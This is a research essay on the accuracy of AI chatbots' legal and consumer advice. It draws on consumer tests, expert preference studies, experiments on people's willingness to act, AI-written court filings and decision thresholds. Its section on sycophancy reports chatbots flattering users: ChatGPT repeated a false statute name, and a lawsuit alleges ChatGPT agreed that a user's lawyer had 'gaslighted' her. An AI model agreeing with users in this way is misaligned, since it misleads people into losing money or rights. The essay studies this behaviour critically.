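The Colombian questions differ from those the public asks. Seven of the ten hardest free-text questions required the name of the judge who wrote a ruling or the number of an article. Few tenants care who wrote a ruling, and a chatbot with web access could look up either fact. The test was also too easy in one respect, because its questions came from people with legal training. A real user may leave out the decisive fact, as the lay students did in the consultations that Zhang and colleagues studied.

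In the study, grader models rated how directly each answer addressed the question. These ratings had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether the answer was correct, so users have little reason to trust an answer more because it addresses their question directly.

### Questions that the public asks

In September 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? put 40 everyday questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel to six AI tools. Its own experts, including staff from its legal and money helplines, marked the replies. Its report *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* gives Perplexity 71 out of 100, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) 70, Gemini 69, Copilot 68, ChatGPT 64 and Meta AI 55. These scores combine accuracy with relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included warnings to consult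 a professional, so they do not show what percentage of answers were wrong.

The individual mistakes are more informative than the totals. Google's AI Overviews and Meta AI told users that they could leave any broadband contract without penalty if speeds stayed below what was promised. That right comes from a voluntary code that only some British providers have signed, so a customer of another provider who cancelled on this advice could owe a termination fee. Laughlin, who led the work for Which?, writes in *Can you trust AI?* that all the tools suggested an airline had to be at fault before passengers could get compensation, which might lead some passengers never to claim. In fact the airline has to prove that the circumstances were extraordinary, and even then it may owe compensation if it could reasonably have got the passengers to their destination on time. The tools also often missed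 differences between the parts of the UK when answering legal questions.

Which? included a false premise in one question by asking how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance". The allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account, was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot accepted the wrong figure and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax authority's rules. Gemini, Perplexity and Meta AI corrected the figure, although Meta AI had the lowest total score of the six tools.

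Advice can also be risky without misstating the law. When asked about a builder who had done a bad job, Gemini suggested withholding payment. Which? advises against this because it can lead to deadlock and may put the customer in breach of contract. A multiple-choice test on contract law would probably not reveal this kind of problem.

*We Tested the AI Chatbots Georgia Parents Are Already Using* describes a smaller test that focused on harm. Georgia Appleseed, a legal charity in the US state of Georgia, gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini four detailed scenarios, such as a child facing a long suspension from school. A staff attorney, an advocate and an AI model scored the twelve replies without being told which chatbot had written them. Claude averaged 31.27 out of 40, Gemini 28.79 and ChatGPT 26.81. All three handled federal education law reasonably well and wrote clearly, scoring 4.42 out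 of 5 for plain language. But they rarely cited Georgia statutes, which a parent preparing for a local disciplinary hearing needs most.

Raters flagged five of the twelve replies as potentially harmful, meaning that a parent could miss a deadline, give up a right or weaken their position. Three of the flags were for ChatGPT. One chatbot inferred a disability from a brief description of a child's behaviour, built a legal strategy on it and drafted a threatening letter to the school. The letter relied on a real federal statute, but nothing showed that it applied to this child. The test is useful mainly for the kinds of error it found, because twelve replies are too few to rank the chatbots and a flag needed only one rater's opinion. Georgia Appleseed also runs a competing AI tool for parents, called Seedmore.

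Answers about how to vote are easier to mark, because registration deadlines and polling days are on record. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report, describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, 13.9% of their answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of all answers, the errors could have misled a voter, such as into missing a deadline or skipping a required step. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

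Claude gave wrong or outdated information in about one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Claude had been the best of three chatbots on Georgia's school law, so a chatbot that does well in one field of law may do poorly in another.

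Of these figures, 13.9% is the closest to an error rate for questions people actually ask. But it covers only one narrow subject, whose rules differ between states and change between elections. It is not a reliable estimate for tenancy or employment questions, where the rate could be higher because the answer depends on the user's facts, or lower because the rules change less often.

### Why law professors preferred the models

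In contrast to these results, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) found that experts consistently preferred AI answers to those of their peers. The participants were sixteen US professors who taught contract law from the same casebook. They wrote questions of the kind that first-year students ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. Each professor answered ten questions that someone else had written. Two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40. NotebookLM, a Google tool, could consult the casebook.

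The professors then compared pairs of anonymous answers and chose the one they would rather give a student. They made 2,918 comparisons, some of them between the two AI systems. When choosing between an AI answer and a professor's, they preferred the AI answer about 75% of the time, and the professor who chose AI answers least often still chose them 56% of the time. The professors could also flag an answer as harmful to a student's learning. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12.1% of the professors' answers, with individual professors ranging from 1% to almost 40%.

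These results are compatible with the errors in the other tests, because the judges only chose the better of two answers, and the better one can still contain a mistake. Salinas and colleagues state that their judges were not grading correctness. The professors were also asked to spend no more than about three minutes writing each answer and to do no research, as if a student had stopped them in the corridor. Doing better than a quick answer from memory is a real achievement, but clients pay lawyers to research their questions.

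The subject matter probably contributes too. First-year contract law consists of settled principles explained in many textbooks, lecture notes and websites. Models have had far less text from which to learn the procedure of a school tribunal in Georgia or the current registration deadline in a Michigan district. The students' questions also largely included the facts needed to answer them, whereas a worried parent may leave some out.

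Another explanation, from Salinas and colleagues, is that earlier legal studies had not tested reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. This may explain part of the contrast with the studies of GPT-4 and its contemporaries, but it fits the Colombian results less well. The two models that Manrique and colleagues classed as reasoning models averaged 0.702 on multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.752 for the others, though neither reasoning model was among the strongest models available.

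Style could be another reason the AI answers won. Longer answers won more often, and no other feature the researchers measured was associated with more wins. But the AI answers won more often than their style alone would predict. Sixteen of the sixty invited professors took part, and those at the most prestigious schools were overrepresented, so the models did not beat a weak group.

Comparisons with practising lawyers are less informative. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (Hemrajani, 2025) compared five models with a lawyer who had one year of litigation experience. The case concerned a customer who found an insect in her drink. Fifty advanced law students rated the results without knowing that a person had written one set. The lawyer scored lower than every model on summarising the case and identifying its issues, despite having up to six hours for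 the task. The models' drafting often matched or surpassed the lawyer's, but they frequently invented material in legal research. One junior lawyer can't represent the profession, and the models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3, date from 2024 or earlier.

In the Thai study, eight models and 42 law students answered the same three essay questions. The examiners did not know that any of the answers came from a machine. They had written the questions for the test, so no model could have been trained on them. The models averaged 13.12 points out of 30, which was within the students' range but below the conventional pass mark of 15.

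Which? and Georgia Appleseed found that chatbots make mistakes that could lead people to lose money or rights. Neither put its questions to human advisers, so their results don't show whether a helpline or a high-street solicitor would make fewer mistakes. Human advisers also make mistakes, and their error rates could serve as a benchmark for chatbots.

### Newer models and web search

Salinas and colleagues later extended their comparison to newer models, with another language model as the judge. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked highest, and every model beat the professors on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranking again measures preference, not correctness. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models than the ones in the Colombian test, and these would probably score higher on the same questions.

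Web search should help most with exact and recent facts. The hardest free-text question in the Colombian test was who wrote a 2025 court ruling. The ruling was too recent for the models to have learned, but a single search could find out who wrote it. Search can also find Georgia's hearing procedure or Michigan's deadline, if the chatbot opens the official page and reads it correctly.

AI tools that search the web often fail to find reliable sources or to follow the ones they cite. Which? found that Google's AI Overviews had relied on a three-year-old Reddit thread for a travel question, and that Copilot had listed Which? as a source but ignored its advice. States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI connected voters with authoritative election information less than half the time. The seven services in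 the voting test, which included Perplexity and two Google products built around search, together gave wrong or outdated answers 13.9% of the time.

Giving a model a reliable text does not guarantee a better answer. NotebookLM had the professors' casebook, yet it won only 40% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no documents. On questions that could be answered from the casebook, it won 42%. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Gemini's training had already covered basic contract law and that whole chapters of extra text may have interfered with NotebookLM's answers. The casebook might have helped more with a subject that the model's training covered less well, such as a local fire code.

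A user may also have to switch search on. When Which? published its results, OpenAI recommended the search tool built into ChatGPT, but Which? noted that such options were often off by default. Two people asking the same chatbot about the same deadline could therefore get answers that come from a web page in one case and from what the model learned in training in the other.

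## How people act on the answers they get

A wrong answer does harm only if someone relies on it. A driver who reads that slower cars must yield to faster traffic may remember from driving lessons that no such rule exists, and ignore the answer. Another driver may believe it. The number of people who follow bad advice therefore depends on the users as well as the chatbot:

people who follow a wrong answer = users × share who get a wrong answer × share of those who don't notice × share of those who act

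Suppose 1,000 tenants ask a chatbot whether they may withhold rent. If 10% get a wrong answer, 70% of those don't notice the error, and 80% of those who don't notice act on the answer, then 56 tenants follow bad advice. If only 50% failed to notice, the number would fall to 40 with the same chatbot. Accuracy tests would not show this difference because they measure only how often the answers are wrong.

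Following advice can also mean doing nothing. A passenger who believed the airline compensation error that Which? found would have no reason to claim, and so might never learn the advice was wrong.

### Would people act on a chatbot's advice?

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with people living in the UK. The experiments used 18 questions, six each on traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real posts in a Reddit forum for UK legal advice. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered all of them, and three lawyers each answered the questions in one field. One of the lawyers co-wrote the paper, but according to the paper none of them had seen ChatGPT's answers.

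In the first two experiments, each participant read nine answers from ChatGPT and nine from the lawyers. For each answer, they rated their agreement with the statement "I would feel confident acting on the advice provided" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). In the first experiment, half of the 100 participants saw a label above each answer naming its source. The second experiment repeated the unlabeled version with 78 new people.

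| | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.55 |
| Experiment 1, source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Experiment 2, source hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.37 |

The effect size is the average gap between a person's two ratings, divided by how much that gap varies from person to person. If the gaps follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.55 means about 71% of people gave ChatGPT the higher rating, and 0.37 means about 64% did. The preference was small, between a quarter and half a point on the nine-point scale. Participants were fairly confident about acting on either kind of advice.

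When participants knew the source, the preference for ChatGPT nearly disappeared, mainly because they rated the lawyers higher than the group that didn't know the source. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have felt they ought to trust a lawyer over a machine. However, the evidence that knowing the source changed the preference is weak (p = 0.04, Bayes factor = 1.58).

In the third experiment, 110 other people judged whether a lawyer or an LLM had written each answer, on a six-point scale from "definitely LLM generated" to "definitely lawyer generated". They did slightly better than chance. Given one answer of each kind, they would rate the lawyer's answer closer to the lawyer end of the scale 59% of the time, compared with 50% if they were guessing.

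The experiments do not show why people prefer AI answers. ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170. They were also harder to read, averaging 72 against the lawyers' 57 on a scale where 50 is difficult and 60 very difficult. Schneiders and colleagues think participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also point out that lawyers tend to hedge, while language models often sound surer than they should. Brevity is unlikely to be the general reason for the preference, because the law professors studied by Salinas and colleagues tended to choose longer answers.

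The participants also reported only their willingness to act, which may differ from what they would actually do. They were paid £9 an hour to read about strangers' problems and had no deposit or deadline of their own at stake. The researchers did not check whether the advice was right, so a high rating for ChatGPT was not necessarily a mistake.

Some of the answers conflicted. One person was building a metal fence, but the council had refused permission and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT took the refusal as a sign that the fence broke local rules and advised complying. The lawyer wrote that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, and that the rules do not restrict its material or colour unless the property is listed or in a place such as a conservation area. Someone who followed ChatGPT's advice might have given up a fence they were entitled to build. Both answers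 cited planning legislation, so a layperson could not have told from the wording which was right.

### AI-written complaints in court

Court filings are better evidence of behaviour, because a person who files an AI-written complaint has used it. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, Kalish (2026) writes that two studies found writing flagged as AI-generated in over 18% of filings by self-represented litigants (people without a lawyer). The published figures are less straightforward than this summary.

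The 18% figure matches one from Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, but they counted complaints by lawyers too. They drew 200 US federal civil complaints at random from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The share flagged then rose every year, from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in the first months of 2026. The last figure is 36 complaints out of 200, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 13% and 24%. Self-represented litigants are underrepresented in the archive the complaints came from, so if they use AI more than lawyers do, the share across all federal complaints is higher.

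Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark cited for Pangram's accuracy included no legal text, and that detectors disproportionately flag the writing of non-native English speakers. Pangram falsely flagged only one of 800 older complaints. That result largely answers the first objection but answers the second less well, because litigants may have written few of those complaints themselves.

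Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied only self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights and "other statutory" cases. His measure of AI writing combines three features: sentences of even length, words that language models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly, so he subtracted their share as a baseline. From ChatGPT's release to 2025, the net share of high-scoring complaints was 13.9% among those that people wrote freely instead of on a court form. The current share is probably higher, because few people used chatbots in the early months of that period.

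Both studies also found that more people are suing without a lawyer. Before ChatGPT, self-represented plaintiffs filed about 11% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. Shah and Levy put the share of self-represented cases at 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The increase is largest in cases that mainly require telling a clear story, such as civil rights and consumer credit cases, and there is essentially no increase in patent and securities cases. This pattern is consistent with AI causing the increase, but neither study can prove that it did.

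State courts hear most American cases, and AI use there may be more common. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) describes a Stanford study of Santa Clara and San Francisco counties in California. The study found that more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed there in 2026, excluding debt collection cases, showed signs of AI-assisted writing.

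A detector can identify AI prose, but it can't show whether someone relied on AI advice. Some of these plaintiffs may have decided to sue on their own, or after talking to a lawyer, and used a chatbot only for the wording.

### Invented citations that courts caught

Reliance is easier to establish when a filing cites a case that does not exist, since the person evidently did not look it up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. It also covers real cases that AI misrepresented. The database held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

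Hicks (2026) writes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. In a separate Canadian count, Law360 Canada reports 111 decisions up to March 2026 that mentioned fictitious cases. In 87 of them (78.4%), the fictitious cases came from self-represented litigants.

Ravel Ferrera Parra, whose case is in Charlotin's database, sued the United States in the Court of Federal Claims without a lawyer. His filings included the line "Would you like additional affidavits, supporting exhibits, or further refinements before submission?", which reads like a chatbot's offer of more help. They also cited a "Tucker v. United States" that does not exist. Another litigant's AI had already invented a case of that name in the same court, perhaps because the Tucker Act gives the court its jurisdiction. The court dismissed Parra's claim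 for lack of jurisdiction and warned him about unverified AI content, but did not penalise him.

Other litigants have had to pay. In Crespo v. Tesla, a Florida plaintiff admitted using AI after citing two invented cases and a false quotation. The court ordered him to apologise to Tesla's lawyer and pay $921 in fees. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) mentions a Missouri appeal in which a self-represented litigant had to pay $10,000.

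The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". That seems fair for invented citations, but judges and opponents may be slower to notice when a real provision does not support the claim. In the Colombian test by Manrique and colleagues, models made that error far more often than they invented a provision.

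The database is also of little use for studying how people use chatbots outside court. In a lawsuit, the opponent has a reason to check every citation, and the judge may check them too. When a chatbot's answer persuades a driver to accept half the repair bill, nobody is likely to check it.

### When the chatbot agrees with the user

Language models tend to agree with what a user already believes or wants, which researchers call sycophancy. ChatGPT's answer to a traffic question in experiments by Schneiders and colleagues is a mild example. A man had got stuck on a speed bump, blocked the road and run away from an angry driver. His child wrote that he now had a ticket under the "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated the name as if it were a real statute and suggested arguing that he had fled from danger. The lawyer thought the ticket was probably under the Road Traffic Regulation Act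 1984, and that the man might have committed the offence by running away, because he left the vehicle where waiting was restricted. The lawyer also thought the circumstances might reduce the penalty.

This kind of agreement can build up over a conversation. A driver asks whether the van was entirely to blame, without mentioning their own speed, and the chatbot says yes. The driver then asks for a letter rejecting the insurer's offer, and the chatbot writes a confident one with citations. The letter makes the claim look stronger to the driver, although the facts of the collision haven't changed and nobody has presented the van driver's side. If a lawyer then doubts the claim, the driver may see this as timidity or even betrayal. In Nippon Life v. OpenAI, the insurer alleges that ChatGPT agreed with a woman that her lawyer had "gaslighted" her, after which she dismissed her lawyers and tried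 to reopen a settled claim.

Cohen-Sasson's results are consistent with such an effect. The complaints he flagged as AI-written looked more professional, with a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.40 in the others. Yet among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the rest. Plaintiffs who filed flagged complaints won judgments no more often than the others, but too few plaintiffs won for this comparison to be of much value.

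Cohen-Sasson offers sycophancy as one explanation but acknowledges that his data cannot separate it from others. Chatbots may also supply citations when the judge needs specific facts, and easier drafting may bring weak claims to court even when no one has flattered the plaintiff. The overall effect appears modest in Shah and Levy's figures. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before ChatGPT and 63% afterwards. If chatbots were persuading many people to file hopeless lawsuits, that share should have risen more.

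### Warnings, labels and source links

Chatbot companies usually warn users in a line of small print. In August 2024, ChatGPT's was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Schneiders and colleagues did not test a warning, but they doubt that such notices are enough, because they work only if people read, understand and act on them, and earlier research found that people rarely read online terms.

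Their first experiment did test a label that identified the source of an answer as a language model but did not mention that the answer might be wrong. Participants who knew the source rated their willingness to act on the answer at 7.42, compared with 7.23 among those who did not know. There was therefore no sign that the label made people more cautious.

Labels appear to have more effect in medicine. In a study by Reis and colleagues, cited by Schneiders and colleagues, participants judged medical advice less reliable and less empathetic when they believed AI was involved, even if a doctor supervised it. In a study of 1,183 people by Riedl and colleagues, participants preferred a doctor working without AI to one assisted by AI, and liked AI alone least. These studies measured opinions of the advice, and someone who distrusts a chatbot may still follow its advice if they cannot afford a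 professional.

A source link lets users check an answer only if they open it and can tell whether the text supports the answer. They would discover an invented case at once, but a link might make a misapplied statute more convincing, because the page exists and looks official.

A warning that makes people rely less on every answer is not necessarily useful, because people also need to act on correct answers. Suppose 100 people ask a question, 90 get a right answer and 10 get a wrong one, and 80% of each group act on what they read. Then 72 people follow good advice and 8 follow bad advice. If a general warning cuts the share who act to 60%, it stops 2 people from following bad advice and 18 from following good advice.

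A statement of uncertainty could work better if the chatbot attached it only to the doubtful part of an answer, such as a local filing deadline. The model would have to identify that part, and Dahl and colleagues found that earlier models were poor at detecting their own mistakes. A chatbot could also make people think before they accept its answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), whom Cohen-Sasson cites, found that this can reduce overreliance on an AI's suggestions. For instance, before drafting the letter, a legal chatbot could ask the driver how the van's insurer would reply.

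## How much accuracy to require before public use

A chatbot that answers every question will get some wrong, while one that declines every question is useless. How sure it should be before it answers depends on the stakes. Suppose a right answer is worth *B* to someone who acts on it, a wrong one costs *H*, and abstention is worth nothing. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected value is

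*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *H*

The system should answer only if this is above zero, which means

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

Suppose a driver asks whether parking on a certain street is free on Sundays. A right answer saves her €20 and a wrong one costs her a €60 fine, so the system should answer only if it is at least 75% sure (60/80). Another driver asks who has priority at an unmarked intersection. A right answer is again worth €20, in time and trouble saved, but a wrong one leads to a collision one time in 50, at an average cost of €99,000. The expected harm is €1,980, so the threshold is 99% (1,980/2,000). A system that is 95% sure of both answers should answer only the parking question.

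*H* has to include losses to other people, such as a cyclist whom the driver hits. If the developer counted only the driver's own expected loss, say €380, the threshold would drop to 95%, and the cyclist would bear much of the extra risk.

### Confidence, and what happens after a refusal

The rule works only if the system's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that answers it rates as 99% likely to be right are right 99% of the time. If they are right only 95% of the time, each answer about priority loses €80 on average (19 − 99), although the system appears to be following the rule. The same overconfidence does little harm on the parking question, where an answer that is right 95% of the time still gains €16 on average.

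Caution is also worth more when the stakes are high, as the Korean fire-law test by Chae and colleagues illustrates. When given every passage they needed, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B were right about equally often (85% and 86%), so a score that counts only right answers would rank Qwen3-32B slightly higher. But GPT-4o declined more questions and got only 1.3% wrong, against 9.5% for Qwen3-32B. At the stakes of the parking question, GPT-4o would gain about €16 per question and Qwen3-32B about €11.50. At the stakes of the priority question, GPT-4o would lose about €9 and Qwen3-32B about €171.

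The formula also sets the value of a refusal at zero, but a refusal can be worth something if it sends the user to a helpline that can answer the question correctly. If the referral is worth *A*, the threshold rises to (*H* + *A*)/(*H* + *B*). A referral worth €10 raises the parking threshold from 75% to 87.5%.

A refusal can also leave people to guess. If a user would act on their own guess, and that guess has a probability *g* of being right, the expected value of refusing is *g* × *B* − (1 − *g*) × *H*. Answering is then better whenever *p* is greater than *g*, however high the stakes. An answer that is 90% likely to be right helps a driver who would otherwise toss a coin about who has priority, because it raises the chance of being right from 50% to 90%, but a driver who would otherwise slow down and let everyone else go first is better off without it. Much of the disagreement about how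 accurate chatbots must be is about whether the typical user would otherwise guess or do the cautious thing.

### From one answer to a whole service

For a service that answers many people,

expected harm = answers × error rate × share acted on × harm per wrong answer

Suppose a service gives 100,000 answers a year, 1% of them are wrong, and users act on half of all answers, right or wrong.

| | Parking question | Priority question |
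|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers acted on | 500 | 500 |
| Expected harm | €30,000 | €990,000 |
| Expected benefit | €990,000 | €990,000 |

The priority service does only as much good as harm, because its accuracy is exactly at the 99% threshold. If users acted on every answer, the good and the harm would both double and still be equal. The service would do more good than harm if users noticed some of the errors. For example, if they acted on wrong answers half as often as on right ones, the threshold would fall to about 98%. The experiments by Schneiders and colleagues give little reason to expect this, since participants felt fairly confident about acting on advice that nobody had checked for them.

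The harm a service adds or prevents depends on what its users would have done without it. If the 100,000 drivers had searched the web instead, and 3% of them had come away with the wrong priority rule, the expected harm would have been €2.97 million, so the chatbot would prevent €1.98 million of it. If they had asked driving instructors who were wrong 0.5% of the time, the chatbot would add €495,000 of harm. The same service could prevent harm for some users and add it for others, and its overall error rate would not show this.

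A separate concern is that one chatbot error can reach everyone who asks the same question. Suppose 1,000 people need to know the same court deadline. If they ask different human advisers, each with an independent 1% chance of error, about ten people will get the wrong date, and very rarely more than 20. If they all ask one chatbot that has a 1% chance of having learned the wrong date, the expected number is also ten, but most likely either nobody or nearly everyone will get the wrong date. A legal-aid office that might be able to help ten people who missed a deadline could not help a thousand.

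Scattered mistakes are also easier to discover, because two neighbours who compare the advice they received will find that it differs. If both used the same flawed chatbot, their answers match and seem to confirm each other. Asking a different chatbot may not help much either, because the models tested by Manrique and colleagues often chose the same wrong option.

Canada's auditor general, Karen Hogan, told members of parliament that the tax agency's chatbot, Charlie, struggled with questions about business taxes because the agency had given it only general information on personal income tax, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Every business owner who used it faced the same gap. The agency could close that gap for everyone by adding the missing material once, whereas it would have to correct a misunderstanding among its call-centre staff person by person.

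### What a test can prove

No test can show that a system never makes mistakes, but a large one can rule out high error rates. If the true error rate is *e*, the probability of answering *n* independent questions correctly is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. A system with an error rate of 1% would answer 300 questions without a mistake only 4.9% of the time. After 300 correct answers with no mistakes, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is under 1%.

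After *n* answers without a mistake, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Supporting a claim of "under 0.1%" therefore takes 3,000 answers without a mistake. If one answer is wrong, the tester needs 473 questions instead of 300 to support "under 1%". Which? put 40 consumer questions to six AI tools, so even a tool that made no mistakes could only have been shown to have an error rate below about 7%.

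The bound applies to the mixture of questions in the test. If 300 questions cover 30 topics equally, each topic has only ten, and ten correct answers support only a claim that the error rate is under 26%. To support a claim of under 1% in each topic, a provider would need 9,000 questions. At ten minutes per answer, a lawyer would spend 1,500 hours marking them. Automatic graders are faster, but their errors matter when the claimed error rate is this low.

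The questions must also be independent. A developer could turn 30 questions into 3,000 by rewording each one a hundred times, but a model that has learned the wrong deadline will probably repeat it in most versions. Such a test shows whether the answers are consistent but gives little evidence of the model's accuracy on the thousands of rules it left out.

Even a large test can mislead if its questions are unlike those that people ask. Lawyers who write test questions tend to include the facts that matter. In the Chinese consultation study by Zhang and colleagues, 44% of the lay students' messages lacked a decisive fact. Suppose a system makes no mistakes on complete questions but answers 10% of incomplete ones wrongly. It would get a perfect score on a test of 3,000 complete questions, but would get 4.4% of real questions wrong if users omitted facts as often as those students did. Testing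 the system on a sample of real users' questions, with the omissions left in, would reveal these errors. The result would still apply only to the version tested, since a new model or a change in the law can introduce new errors.

### How often human advisers are wrong

In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, sent undercover investigators to 19 tax preparers at randomly selected offices of commercial chains in one metropolitan area. The investigators posed as taxpayers in one of two scenarios, a waitress or a mechanic (McTigue 2014, *Paid Tax Return Preparers*, testimony to a Senate committee). The agency had worked out the correct returns beforehand with input from tax experts.

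Tax preparers calculated the wrong refund in 17 of 19 visits. Six errors were of $100 or less, while the other eleven overstated the refund by between $654 and $3,718, which could expose the taxpayer to enforcement. The error rate is therefore 89% if any wrong amount counts, and 58% if only the large ones do. In 12 visits, the preparer failed to report income such as cash tips. Some preparers also didn't ask necessary questions about eligibility for a tax credit, much as chatbots often fail to ask for missing facts.

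The sample was too small to represent the industry. It also left out law firms and accountants, and the state did not regulate tax preparers. In larger data from 2006 to 2009, 60% of returns by paid preparers had errors, compared with 50% of those that people prepared themselves. People with complicated taxes were more likely to hire a preparer, so the difference does not show that preparers made things worse.

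A more recent measure is closer to a chatbot's work. For the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors phoned the tax agency 167 times with general questions and reviewed 153 recordings of real calls, 51 on each of three subjects. Some of the real callers had asked about their own accounts, such as the status of an application. The table shows how often the agents' answers were accurate.

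| Subject | Auditors' test calls | Real calls, general questions | Real calls, questions about an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

The 17% accuracy for individual taxes applies only to general questions, which made up about a fifth of the calls that agents answered. If that share holds for individual taxes, the recordings imply an accuracy of about 84% across all calls on that subject (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 93%). The agency's own reports had put accuracy and call quality above 87%. The same phone line can therefore have low or high measured accuracy, depending on the questions. The recordings probably included only about ten general calls per subject, so their percentages are rough.

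The agency's internal checks were also unreliable. In one case, an evaluator rated a call as accurate after assessing only one of the agent's answers, although the others were wrong. Accuracy and completeness made up 9% of an agent's performance score, compared with 45% for keeping to the schedule and handling calls quickly.

The auditors also asked Charlie and publicly available AI tools six questions. Charlie answered two correctly and the other tools answered five. A score of five out of six is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 36% to over 99%. The agency has since moved Charlie to generative AI, which scored about 90% in tests before release, according to Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA's $18 Million 'Charlie' Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*. If that figure held for real users, Charlie would be accurate enough for the parking question but far short of the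 99% needed for the priority question.

### A fixed floor, or parity with people

The simplest requirement would be a fixed floor, such as 95% of answers right. Customers could understand it, and an independent laboratory could test a service before the public used it. Testing beforehand matters because people who ask a legal question usually can't judge the answer themselves. Regulators already set floors for human advisers, mostly through exams. McTigue cites an earlier analysis of returns in Oregon, which requires tax preparers to pass a test. The odds that a paid preparer's return was accurate were 72% higher there than for a comparable return in the rest of the country. California required education but no test, and its returns were less likely to be accurate than those elsewhere. Evidence from two states doesn't prove that the test made the difference, but it is encouraging for exams.

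A single minimum accuracy for all questions would nevertheless approve some harmful services and ban some beneficial ones. A 95% minimum would approve the priority service, which loses €80 per answer at that accuracy, and ban a parking service that is right 90% of the time and gains €12 per answer. A provider could also meet the minimum by declining every difficult question, so a regulator would have to ask for the share of questions answered as well as the share of those answers that were right.

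A regulator could require a chatbot to be as accurate as a human adviser instead of setting a numerical threshold, but it would then have to decide which adviser to use for comparison. A chatbot that matched the Canada Revenue Agency's call centre on general questions about individual taxes could be wrong most of the time. The experts in CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) thought it risky for the agency to turn to AI while its own staff struggled to give accurate answers. Matching a good solicitor would be a stricter standard, but researchers have rarely measured how often solicitors are wrong on the questions the public asks. To make the comparison, they would have to give chatbots and solicitors the same questions and mark the answers without knowing who wrote them.

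A chatbot's users would not be as well protected as a solicitor's clients, even if the chatbot and the solicitor had the same error rate. A client who loses money through a solicitor's mistake can complain to a regulator and often claim against insurance. A chatbot with the same average error rate as a thousand solicitors could also give all its users the same wrong deadline.

### Better than no help

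The access-to-justice reply is that such comparisons set the bar too high, because many people can't afford any lawyer. Dai (2024), in *Who Wants a Robo-Lawyer Now?*, argues that chatbots are on balance a benefit in public legal services and that their risks look manageable. This position replaces the formula's threshold, *H*/(*H* + *B*), with the user's own chance of being right. A tenant who would otherwise guess at the length of her notice period can gain from a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time, and accuracy tests don't measure what she loses if it refuses to answer.

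The case for allowing imperfect chatbots is weaker when someone without help would have done nothing and been safe. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) asked four attorneys to each review ten chatbot conversations in their own field. The attorneys found incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous advice. In immigration conversations, the chatbots collected too little information and presented muddled options, some of which could make migrants more visible to officials seeking to deport them. Without advice, a migrant might never have filed an application. Some chatbots also asked for sensitive details that they didn't need to give the advice.

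Forty conversations are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the attorneys did not compare the users with people who had no help. Escher and colleagues consider it unclear whether chatbots leave people better off than no help would. A study could settle this by offering a chatbot to a randomly chosen half of a group of people with legal problems and comparing how the two halves' cases turned out.

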